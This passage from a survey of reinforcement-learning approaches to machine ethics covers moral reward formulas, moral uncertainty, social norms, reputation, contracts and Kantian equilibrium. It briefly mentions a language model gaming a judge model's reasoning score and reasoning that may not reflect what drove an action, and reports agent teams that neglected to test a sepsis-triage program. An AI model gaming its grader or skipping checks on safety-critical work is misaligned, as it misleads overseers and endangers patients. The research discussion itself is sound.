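*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) let agents choose their partners, which the first study did not. Each population had 16 agents of nine types: the selfish agent, four of the moral agents (all but the mixed one), and four opposites that aimed for low total payoffs, inequality, defection in general or defection against cooperators. Eight agents were of one type, and each of the other types had one agent. In every episode, each agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Training lasted 30,000 episodes.

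Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best, with about 70% of agents cooperating by the end. With a deontological majority, about 60% did, although the deontological agents themselves almost always cooperated. They tended to pick partners that were rewarded for low total payoffs or for defecting, and these partners exploited them.

The fine explains this choice. Agents acted at random in 5% of rounds, so even an agent that had learned always to cooperate would defect by accident in about 2.5%. The fine for these accidents averaged 0.125 per round if the partner had just cooperated and zero if it had just defected. The difference is tiny, but nothing else affects a deontological agent's reward. Overall, it earned the lowest game payoff of any type while often collecting a high moral reward. Tennant and colleagues call its behaviour "self-sabotaging" and warn that introducing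 such agents could reward aggressive ones.

Selfish agents cooperated most in populations with a majority of equality agents, at close to 40%, compared with about 10% among utilitarians. Equality agents themselves cooperated only about 40% of the time, but they do best by matching their partners, so selfish agents may have had something to lose by defecting. Selfish agents have no such incentive to cooperate when the majority always cooperates.

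### Language models trained on the same rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Developers usually give a language model values by training it on people's preferences between answers, which leaves the values implicit in the data. An explicit reward lets anyone inspect the values, but someone has to write it for each environment. In this study, the prompt contained the payoffs and both players' last moves, and the model had to answer "action1" or "action2". It trained against tit-for-tat or another learning model.

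The model learned to defect against tit-for-tat when its reward was the game payoffs, and to cooperate when it was given the utilitarian reward. With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator. It also came to cooperate in general, even though, as Tennant and colleagues point out, defecting against a defector satisfied the norm just as well. "Action1" always meant cooperating in the main training prompt, so the model may have cooperated in general partly because it had learned to produce that word.

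A fourth reward combined the game payoff with the fine, which fills the gap in the duty. If the fine is larger than 1, an agent that considers only the current round does better by cooperating with a cooperator. After the other player defects, there is no fine, so the payoffs favour defecting. The result should be close to tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, the trained model cooperated about half the time and avoided defecting against a cooperator. This seems the most sensible of the agents in these studies, and it is the only one whose reward combines a duty with its own payoff.

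The researchers also trained models on game payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The models lost some of their selfish behaviour during training, and in later tests they played much like models trained only on moral rewards. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games were too similar to the training game to show that the models had learned a general principle.

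*MoralReason* instead rewards the model's moral reasoning. Its method worked for utilitarian and deontological reasoning but had trouble with virtue ethics. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) brings the idea back to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the reward

game payoff + β × score for reasoning

A second language model awards the score, from 0 to 4. It checks, among other things, whether the reasoning is consistent with deontology and supports the chosen action. Nobody had compared its scores with human moral judgements. This design could distinguish a model that cooperates on principle from one that cooperates by habit, but only if the reasoning the model writes is what led it to act. A model can also raise its score by learning what kind of writing the second model scores highly.

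*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses no rewards during training. It first calculates the best action under a selfish utility function and under a moral one that includes a form of universalisation, then trains GPT-4o to copy the answers.

### Agents that are unsure which theory is right

Each of these agents uses a single reward formula, with no allowance for doubt about whether it is the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman designed agents that divide their confidence, or credence, between several moral theories, each with its own reward. The obvious method is to multiply each reward by the credence in its theory and add the results. The mixed agent's reward has this form, with β as the credence in equality.

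Adding different theories' rewards raises the same problem of scale as adding different agents' rewards. Against a defector in the standard game, the utilitarian reward is 1 higher for cooperating, and the equality reward is 0.6 higher for defecting. If the designer puts the equality reward on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the difference of 0.6 becomes 60, and an agent with 98% credence in utilitarianism will defect.

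Ecoffet and Lehman therefore have the agent choose actions by a vote among the theories. Under Nash voting, each theory has a limited supply of votes, and training determines how they are distributed over an episode. A theory's influence depends on the agent's credence in it. Under variance voting, the agent rescales the theories' preferences to have the same average spread, then weights them by credence.

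A simplified example of variance voting counts only immediate rewards and assumes that the other agent cooperates and defects equally often. The agent divides its credence between the deontological rule and ethical egoism, the view that each agent should pursue its own interest. In the standard game, egoism always favours defecting by 1. The rule favours cooperating by 5 after the other agent has cooperated and has no preference after a defection. Rescaling turns egoism's 1 into 2 and the rule's 5 into about 2.8, and a fine of any other size would also become about 2.8. With equal credences, the agent therefore cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, which is tit-for-tat. It needs only about 41% credence in the rule to behave this way.

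Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in simple grid versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means harming one. Each method has a flaw. Nash voting rarely selects a compromise that is no theory's first choice, even if it is acceptable under every theory. In variance voting, adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can change the outcome, because it widens the spread of ratings under theories that rate it very low, which makes their other preferences count for less.

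Voting can stop an agent from taking one theory to extremes, but any flaws in the formulas carry over into the vote. For example, if none of the formulas includes consent, voting between them won't protect it. Someone also has to choose the theories and the credences.

### Is the fine a duty?

The deontological reward captures one feature of duty-based ethics, in that it depends on how the agent treats someone who has just cooperated, not on how much good results. Tennant and colleagues also call it "norm-based", which describes it well. They cite Kant too, but that comparison is much harder to defend.

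If an agent's reward combines its game payoff with a penalty for breaking a rule, the agent will break the rule when the gain exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of only 0.5, it will exploit a cooperator in the standard game, because 4 − 0.5 is more than 3. The agent in the first study never does this, but only because its reward includes no gain from breaking the rule. When two duties conflict, the agent also adds up the penalties on each side, so enough minor breaches can outweigh a serious one.

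*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) avoids this. Its agent learns from a moral judge which duty takes priority, for example that rescuing a drowning person comes before not pushing someone on a bridge. The agent then ignores the lesser duty, however large a penalty might have been attached to breaking it. Ordering duties this way is still difficult for existing methods. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found key limitations in standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning using *MoralityGym*, a set of tests with ranked norms. Whether some other reward could express duty is a separate question.

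The formula also cannot explain why this rule is a duty. One of the hostile agents in the population study, which Tennant and colleagues call "malicious deontological", uses the same formula with the sign reversed, so it gets +5 for defecting against a cooperator. Both agents follow a norm that someone gave them. Kant thought moral agents could test a proposed rule by asking whether they could will it as a universal law, and neither agent has anything like that test.

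The difference is clearer when agents can choose their partners, because deontological agents then keep their record clean by avoiding anyone they could wrong. Kant discusses a similar temptation in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he writes that we have a duty to seek out the places where poor people are found, and not to avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful feelings. A person who kept company only with liars to avoid betraying anyone honest would have misunderstood the purpose of honesty. Kant would add that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, which excludes actions done to avoid penalties.

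### Is the bonus a virtue?

The kindness reward is 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Subtracting 5 from both gives 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting, which looks like a duty never to defect. In an endless task, this subtraction does not change which policy is best. Tennant and colleagues classify kindness as an internal norm and the deontological rule as an external one, but the formulas do not show where a norm comes from. The two agents differ in whom their rules cover: kindness applies to every partner, and the deontological rule applies only to partners that have just cooperated.

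For Aristotle, a virtue involves judgement about particular cases. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the generous person gives to the right people, in the right amounts and at the right time. Someone who gives indiscriminately has the vice of excess. The kindness agent, which cooperates with a defector in every round, is closer to that vice. The equality agent at least responds to its partner, but a just person, unlike this agent, would presumably prefer equal shares of 3 to equal shares of 2.

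Learning itself fits Aristotle better. He held that people become just by doing just things, and a Q-learner also acquires a settled way of acting through repetition. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this idea by treating virtues as stable habits that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. The kindness agent's habit persists across partners, since it treats all of them alike. It would probably not survive a change in incentives, because it depends on the agent's bonus. If a designer replaced that bonus with game payoffs and continued training, the new reward would favour unlearning the habit. The language models' selfish habits weakened in a similar way when their reward changed.

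The utilitarian label fits best, because utilitarianism also ranks outcomes by a sum. But the sum here covers only two agents and treats points in a game as welfare.

### The case for simple models

Tennant and colleagues describe their agents as "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and a starting point for more complex ones, though philosophers would object at least to some of the names given to the agents. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, see a wider trend of building moral agents this way while setting aside work in moral philosophy.

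But simple formulas also make mistakes easier to trace. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) argues for combining explicit principles with learning. Hand-written rules can contradict one another and adapt poorly to new situations, while values inferred entirely from data are hard to inspect. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes adding learned reward models to the predefined moral rewards. This could bring in considerations that no one thought to write down, but it would make the rewards somewhat less transparent.

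The deontological agent shows the advantage of writing a reward as a formula. Its reward seemed harmless when the researchers assigned its partners, but once the agent could choose them, it sought out aggressors. The one-line formula was enough to explain why. A learned reward might have had the same flaw without anyone being able to find it.

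## Social norms, sanctions and contracts

The deontological agent that Tennant and colleagues trained follows its rule because a designer made its reward penalise violations. People learn many of their rules from one another, and it is mostly other people who enforce them. Several researchers have tried to reproduce this by leaving their agents largely selfish and changing what the group punishes, what others know about an agent's past, or which payments and agreements are possible. These methods can produce a lot of cooperation, but most of them would work just as well for rules that nobody should want.

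### Habits, conventions, norms and moral rules

Female fruit flies that watch other females mate come to prefer males of the same colour as those females' mates, and the preference can spread and become a local tradition. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* asks whether this is enough to make the flies normative creatures, or whether a norm also needs enforcement. If norms need enforcement, the flies have only a shared habit, since no fly has to penalise another for choosing differently.

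A convention, such as driving on the right, is a regularity that each person wants to follow as long as the others do, so it needs little enforcement. A social norm often requires people to do something they would rather not do, such as wait in a queue, and others disapprove of those who push in. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines social norms as patterns of group behaviour that depend on other members' approval and disapproval.

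Moral rules are harder to separate from social norms, because one rule can be both. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* reports the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm only if others who matter to them follow it too or approve of it. Many people regard moral rules as unconditional. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong will usually still think so after learning that all their neighbours are cruel, even if their own behaviour gets worse.

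### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that start without knowing what their group forbids. The agents can punish one another with a beam, and every agent learns of each hit and each time an agent could have hit another but did not. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish in a given situation. The agent then receives a bonus for punishing where its classifier predicts punishment and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing where it does not.

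In one game, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by agreeing on one, but planting takes time away from eating. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier settled more firmly on a single colour than ordinary learners did, and earned more reward even after counting the losses from punishment. They did not hit each other noticeably more often, so the gain must have come from whom they hit. Agents with the classifier also did better in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which no apples grow if the group cleans both equally.

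Some groups settled on planting blue berries. If a few agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn this as the norm, and continued punishment sustains it. The norm then keeps the group planting blue, even though an all-red field would give half the agents twice as much per berry and the other half the same amount as blue does.

The norms were also fragile when the classifiers kept learning. The group's earnings rose early and then fell, so Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. One possible reason for the fall is that once a behaviour disappears, the classifier gets no more examples of it being punished and stops classifying it as forbidden.

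### Practice in enforcing rules

If enforcement is a skill that agents can lose or fail to acquire, rules with no other purpose might help by giving them practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, collect berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, every further berry earns it only 1 point, and by then it has usually eaten so many others that it cannot tell which one caused the drop.

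The agents again have a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some conditions, eating a forbidden berry changes how an agent looks to the others, and hitting an agent marked this way earns the punisher a net 15 points. The researchers compared a world with no rules, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

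Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the taboo they did, because the punishment came soon after the offence. They had to learn to punish first, however. A berry is worth 4 and a punishment costs 35, so leaving a forbidden berry alone pays only if the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%. (This ignores the poison, which the agents had not worked out.)

The taboo on the harmless berry roughly doubled the opportunities for offences, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, but agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately. Agents with both taboos learned to punish sooner and then ate less poison. When the researchers placed single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent, those trained with both taboos were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poison.

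The benefit was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and the group with the pointless rule earned significantly more in three of them, all in the middle. Only two of these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) presents an earlier formal model that gives a different reason for such rules. If the rules do not themselves lower members' payoffs, groups with more of them do better because members get more chances to see whether their group still enforces its rules.

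The researchers chose both taboos and programmed the marking and the bounty. They write in an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), that the agents don't need to understand what a rule is. An agent that punishes here is more like a bounty hunter than an indignant neighbour, and it would lose its bounties if every agent obeyed the taboos.

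### Reputation

Direct retaliation requires the same two agents to meet again, which may never happen in a large population. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent helps someone today and a third agent, knowing this, helps it later. The group then needs a norm for judging who deserves a good reputation. Four such norms differ only in how they judge an agent's treatment of partners with bad reputations:

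| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad partner | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad partner | bad | good | good | bad |

In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) compared these norms in a population of 500 Q-learners. Agents met at random to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each seeing its own and its partner's reputation. The population came to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing but collapsed into defection under the other two norms.

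The table suggests why. Image scoring gives an agent a bad reputation for refusing anyone, so refusing a cheat damages an agent's reputation as much as cheating does. Shunning gives a bad reputation to anyone who meets a partner with a bad reputation, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread. Even with a good norm, cooperation took over only after enough agents had started to treat partners according to their reputations. Stern judging needed fewer such agents than simple standing, and some versions of Q-learning reached the required number more easily than others.

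*Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) models a population with a majority group of 45 agents and a minority group of 5. In each encounter, one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 10, and it sees the other's reputation and whether they belong to the same group. Actions and judgements go wrong 1% of the time. Smit and Santos ran each social norm 50 times for 250,000 encounters and measured fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's. The norm called stern judging produced high levels of both cooperation and fairness.

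They also tried a mixed norm, with stern judging for encounters within a group and image scoring for encounters between groups. Some populations still learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority received help. The mixed norm applies to both groups in the same way, so the difference in their sizes may explain this bias. If partners meet at random, a majority agent meets a minority agent in about one encounter in ten, so it has little to lose by treating the minority badly, while a minority agent depends on the majority for about nine encounters in ten.

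Stern judging, the successful norm, is also harsh because it gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps an agent with a bad reputation, even one assigned by mistake. Simple standing lets agents help those with bad reputations without penalty, but it is harder to establish.

### Reputation in human groups

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, are among the few researchers in this field who have compared their agents with people playing the same game. They trained 120 agents in Cleanup and had 120 people play it, in groups of five. In addition to its apples, each agent received the reward

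−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is the amount of pollution the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. This has the form of the envy and guilt penalties, but with work in place of payoffs. Since α was about fifteen times β, agents mainly disliked contributing less than the others, and slightly disliked contributing more.

In one condition, players could tell each other apart and see how much each had recently cleaned. In the other, all players looked alike and could not see each other's contributions. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. This is unsurprising for the agents, because their extra reward depended on contribution numbers that anonymity scrambled.

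How the groups organised the work is a better test, because nobody had programmed it. People and agents both took turns cleaning the river instead of dividing it into territories, and both did so more when they were identifiable. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that groups settled on turn-taking because it is easier to discover. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river soon finds fewer apples, and so learns when to go and clean. A player wandering at random is unlikely to discover the advantages of keeping to one stretch of river.

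The agents in this model are built to treat cleaning as the behaviour that counts, a limitation Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. The model therefore shows how a group might comply with a norm it already shares, but not where the norm came from. These agents also value their standing for its own sake, while the Q-learners in the reputation games value it only because it brings them help.

### Paying for cooperation

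Agents can also reward one another. In the two-player version of the Escape Room, a game from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary selfish learners never earn anything, because neither learns to pull the lever. If the agent at the door gave the other 2 points, it would end up with 8 and the other with 1.

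Letting agents pay each other as an ordinary action is not enough, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate function that sets payments for the others' actions. After the recipients have updated their policies, the agent adjusts this function based on how the change affected its own game reward, minus the cost of the payments. This is a form of opponent shaping that uses payments instead of retaliation. The agents consistently reached the best outcome in the Escape Room and found a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup. Yang and colleagues also proved that two such agents converge on mutual cooperation in a simple repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

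In the standard game, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so any payment between 1 and 2 for cooperating benefits both. If each agent pays 1.5 whenever the other cooperates, cooperating becomes better than defecting by 0.5 whatever the other does, and the payments cancel out when both cooperate. The range of workable payments is much wider in the Escape Room. A payment of 1.01 would get an agent to pull the lever as surely as a payment of 5, but would leave that agent with almost no gain.

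### Binding contracts

An agent that rewards others for cooperating can later stop. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents agree to binding contracts in advance. One agent proposes a contract that specifies transfers of reward based on what happens in the game. If all the others accept, the environment makes the transfers automatically; otherwise, they play the original game.

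A contract for the standard game might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to transfer 1.5 units of reward to the cooperator. Both agents then earn 2.5 when one defects and the other cooperates. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and defecting 2.5, and against a defector, cooperating earns 2.5 and defecting 2, so both agents cooperate out of self-interest. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can see the full state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium in which agents make only credible threats yields the highest possible total reward. In their experiments, learning agents found policies that achieved this total in simple matrix games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

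Contracts require each party's agreement, which rewards for altruism and fairness do not. But the theorem concerns only the total reward, not how it is divided. In the standard game, the proposer can demand an extra payment of 0.99, and a selfish partner will accept because the 2.01 it keeps is more than the 2 it would get from mutual defection. Agents outside the contract have no say in it, so two sellers could use a contract to keep their prices high.

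### A vote for a sovereign

The contracts also depend on an enforcer that never fails and requires no resources. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, models four Q-learners that can vote to create an enforcer based on Hobbes's sovereign. They move around a 4 × 4 grid, claim squares, and farm 1 point per turn for each square they hold. An agent that invades another agent's square gains 10 points, and the victim loses 25.

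After each round of moves, the agents vote on whether to defer to a sovereign. If more than half vote to defer, everyone must stay at home and farm until the next vote, and everyone gets a bonus (10 points in the formal definition, 15 in the description of the experiments). If the vote fails, those who voted for the sovereign lose 10 points. The agents also learn from one another's experience as if it were their own. Over 250,000 steps and three runs, invasions fell to zero and the group's total rose quickly, while ordinary Q-learners improved slowly and erratically.

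It is hard to say how much of this the sovereign achieved by keeping the peace. An agent holding a quarter of the board farms 4 points per turn, much less than the bonus, which no agent produces. The ordinary Q-learners could also receive the bonus, but Long did not let them learn from it. Hobbes's subjects obey mainly because they fear punishment and want security, whereas these agents may have voted for the sovereign to get the bonus.

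### Following a pattern

In all these models, agents follow a norm because doing so brings them more reward. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo, who also worked on the experiments with poisonous berries and public punishment, and his colleagues, offers a different account. It argues that people mostly act by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and that they answer by completing a pattern from memory and context, much as a language model predicts the next word. Sanctions still matter in this account because they help teach people the pattern, but nobody has to estimate the reward from each option.

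If a group in Cleanup fines anyone who neglects the river and later stops the fines, a Q-learner will keep cleaning only until its estimates reflect the change. Someone who cleans because that is what members of the group do will probably continue for as long as the others do. People often seem to follow norms for this second reason, for example by keeping to table manners when nobody could object.

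The two accounts can be hard to tell apart by observing behaviour. A designer could get similar conduct from a reward-maximising agent by adding a reward for conformity, roughly as Vinitsky and colleagues did for punishing. On the pattern-following account, people who break with custom on principle would need another pattern to follow, such as that of the conscientious objector, and the theory would have to explain why they chose it.

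### When responsibility belongs to nobody

Language models learn to continue patterns in text before their developers train them with rewards, and one of those patterns seems to be that team members stick to their own tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. All the agents shared the goal of making the project succeed, so this was not a social dilemma.

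One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

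Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, an effect psychologists have studied in bystanders to emergencies. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained much less on the recommender task.

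Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked much better, and worked best when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. The document seems to have made agents more cautious but no more likely to check the result.

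A norm that binds everyone equally may therefore be less effective than a role assigned to one agent. This partly supports Hobbes, though a safety lead has far less power than a sovereign. The study covers only Claude models and treats the single agent's choice as the standard. It also shows that good behaviour can fail because of another norm, against rewriting other people's work without permission, which is usually sensible because such rewriting can do harm.

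### Good norms, pointless norms and cruel ones

The most serious objection to these models as accounts of ethics is that their enforcement mechanism works the same way whatever the rule. A selfish agent obeys a rule if the chance of punishment times its size exceeds what the agent loses by obeying. That comparison does not include the forbidden act's effects on anyone. The agents in the berry experiment learned to leave safe food alone by the same process that taught them to avoid poison, and would presumably have learned to shun a particular group of agents if the researchers had marked everyone who helped that group. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

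They reply that for social science this is "a feature not a bug", because human societies work the same way. Foot-binding, for example, lasted for centuries in China, and families who rejected it risked their daughters' chances of marriage. Rules about how to punish also vary greatly between societies, which *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* takes as a sign that people learn them. People may enforce norms without much thought. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that familiar behaviour makes people feel good and therefore friendly, while unfamiliar behaviour makes them feel bad and therefore hostile.

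A model in which only decent norms survived would be a poor model of any known society, so the survival of bad norms in these models does not make them unrealistic. This defence is less useful to an engineer. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on a society's stories may keep alive norms that the society has recently abandoned, and the fact that people are also slow to change does not justify building such a robot.

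An agent whose only notion of wrongdoing is a prediction of what its group will punish does not help those who want a model of ethics. People can recognise that their group will punish something and still think it right. Opponents of foot-binding knew that it was customary and objected that it was cruel. Such an agent could treat their objection only as a mistaken prediction about what the group would punish. In Bicchieri's terms, it has social norms but no unconditional norms by which to judge them.

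As a partial remedy, Hughes and colleagues suggest letting groups compete and discarding norms that do not lead to high welfare. This would probably remove many pointless rules and some cruel ones. But this process would select norms by the welfare of the group as a whole, so it could keep a norm in Cleanup that forced the same two members to clean the river forever, because the group could still grow many apples.

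## Universalisation and Kantian equilibrium

An agent that learns its rules from what its group punishes cannot evaluate whether those rules are good. Kant's test for a rule, whether one could will that everyone follow it, does not depend on what a group enforces. *How we cooperate … perhaps*, by the economist John Roemer (2015), adapted the idea to games, and *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) built a learning algorithm around his version. Its agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without altruism, threats or fines, as long as the other agents learn the same way.

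### One choice for everyone

To check for a Nash equilibrium, an agent considers what would happen if it alone changed its action. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh (2020), in *Universalizing and the we*, contrast this with the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone changed. Roemer's simplest version applies to symmetric games, where all players have the same actions to choose from and nobody's payoff depends on who they are. An action a* is a Kantian equilibrium if

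V(a*, …, a*) ≥ V(a, …, a) for every action a

where V is the payoff each player gets when all act alike. In the standard game, this compares the 3 from mutual cooperation with the 2 from mutual defection, so the equilibrium is to cooperate. The 4 from exploiting a cooperator plays no part, because the players cannot both get it.

Players in this model care only about their own payoffs. Roemer distinguishes cooperation from altruism, since two people may build a house together simply because each needs somewhere to live. Elsewhere, he writes that ordinary players treat the others as part of the environment, while Kantian players treat them as part of the action. One of his examples is a lake where each person's fishing lowers the return on everyone else's. Fishers who optimise separately catch too much. If they all have the same preferences and each puts in the effort they would like everyone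 to put in, they fish the lake efficiently.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reached the same answer by a different argument. In 1983 he invited twenty friends to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each choosing a single action to use against all nineteen others. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter reasoned that if logic determines an answer, the answer is the same for everybody, just as two children in different towns get the same result when they divide 507 by 13. Perfect reasoners who know this about one another can rule out mixed outcomes and need only compare the two uniform ones. He called such reasoners superrational.

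Hofstadter was disappointed when fourteen of his friends defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, argued that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Hofstadter agreed that it would not affect them, but claimed that a player's own reasoning is evidence of how the others have reasoned, even if their answers are already in sealed envelopes. This holds only if the players do reason alike, and his friends evidently did not. Roemer's definition avoids the problem, because a player can ask which action it would prefer everyone to take even if it does not believe that the others will take it. But acting on the answer is risky without some such belief.

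Programs can meet Hofstadter's condition more literally than people because, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, they may share the same source code. But shared code is not enough by itself to produce cooperation, since two copies of an ordinary Q-learner often both defect.

### How Kant-Q learns

A Kant-Q agent keeps a table like an ordinary Q-learner's, except that each entry is for an action that every agent takes. In each state, it has one estimate of its future reward if everyone cooperates now and another if everyone defects. It has no entry for defecting while another agent cooperates.

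In each round, the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and sometimes a random one. It then observes its own reward, the next state and a match bit, which is 1 if every agent took the same action and 0 otherwise. The agent updates the entry for that action as a Q-learner would, but only after a match. In the experiments, the learning rate for the nth update of an entry is 1/n^0.7, so the first update replaces the old value.

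Here is how agent 1's table might change over four rounds of the standard game with γ = 0.9. For simplicity, there is only one state and both entries start at 0, although Kant-Q draws the starting values at random.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's payoff | Entry for "all cooperate" | Entry for "all defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 2 | 0 | 2 |
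| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 1 | 4.8 | 2 |

The 4.8 in round 3 is 3 + 0.9 × 2. Agent 1 learns nothing from the rounds in which one agent exploits the other. Over time, the entry for cooperating approaches 30, the value of an endless run of 3s. The entry for defecting approaches 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, because it is calculated as if everyone will go back to cooperating in the next round.

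With a partner that chooses at random, a Kant-Q agent discards half the rounds, and in the rest it gets 2 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Ordinary learners, by contrast, defect early in training because they get more for defecting than for cooperating.

Ignoring mismatches also solves the problem of learning alongside agents whose policies change. These changes affect how often two agents match, but the outcome of a matched round depends only on the game. Each agent therefore learns as if it were alone and choosing for everyone, so the usual guarantees for Q-learning hold again.

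### What the theorems guarantee

Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that every symmetric Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a Kantian equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A policy is such an equilibrium exactly when it is optimal in the single-agent problem where one choice fixes everyone's action.

They also prove that all the agents' tables converge, with probability 1, to the same limit, and that taking the action with the highest entry in that limit is a Kantian equilibrium. For this to hold, the agents must keep matching on every action in every state, and the learning rates must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (for each entry, their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares bounded). If one common action is strictly best in every state, all the agents favour it after some finite time. If two are tied, the tables still converge, but the agents may keep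 breaking the tie differently from one another forever.

The outcome is also Pareto efficient in games that Roemer calls strictly monotone, where a player's payoff either always rises or always falls when any other player's action changes in a given direction. If the payoffs from everyone acting alike also follow the same order, each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the standard game, each player gets 3 instead of 2.

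Efficiency here is only relative to outcomes without randomisation. If both agents in the standard game cooperate with probability p, each expects 2 + p, so always cooperating is best. But if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 8 instead of 4, each would expect 2 + 5p − 4p², which reaches its maximum of about 3.56 at p = 0.625. Players who could randomise would all prefer this to the 3 they get from always cooperating, even though each would have a 23% chance of being exploited. Roemer derives the general condition for this and notes that Kantian cooperation may fall short of what we intuitively consider ideal.

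### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a fishery

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate unconditionally in all five runs. Independent Q-learners and Friend-Q agents learned to defect. Friend-Q agents assume that others will act to maximise the Friend-Q agent's own payoff, so they defect and expect their partner to cooperate. Q-learners trained on the group's average reward also cooperated, so this game does not distinguish Kantian reasoning from reward sharing.

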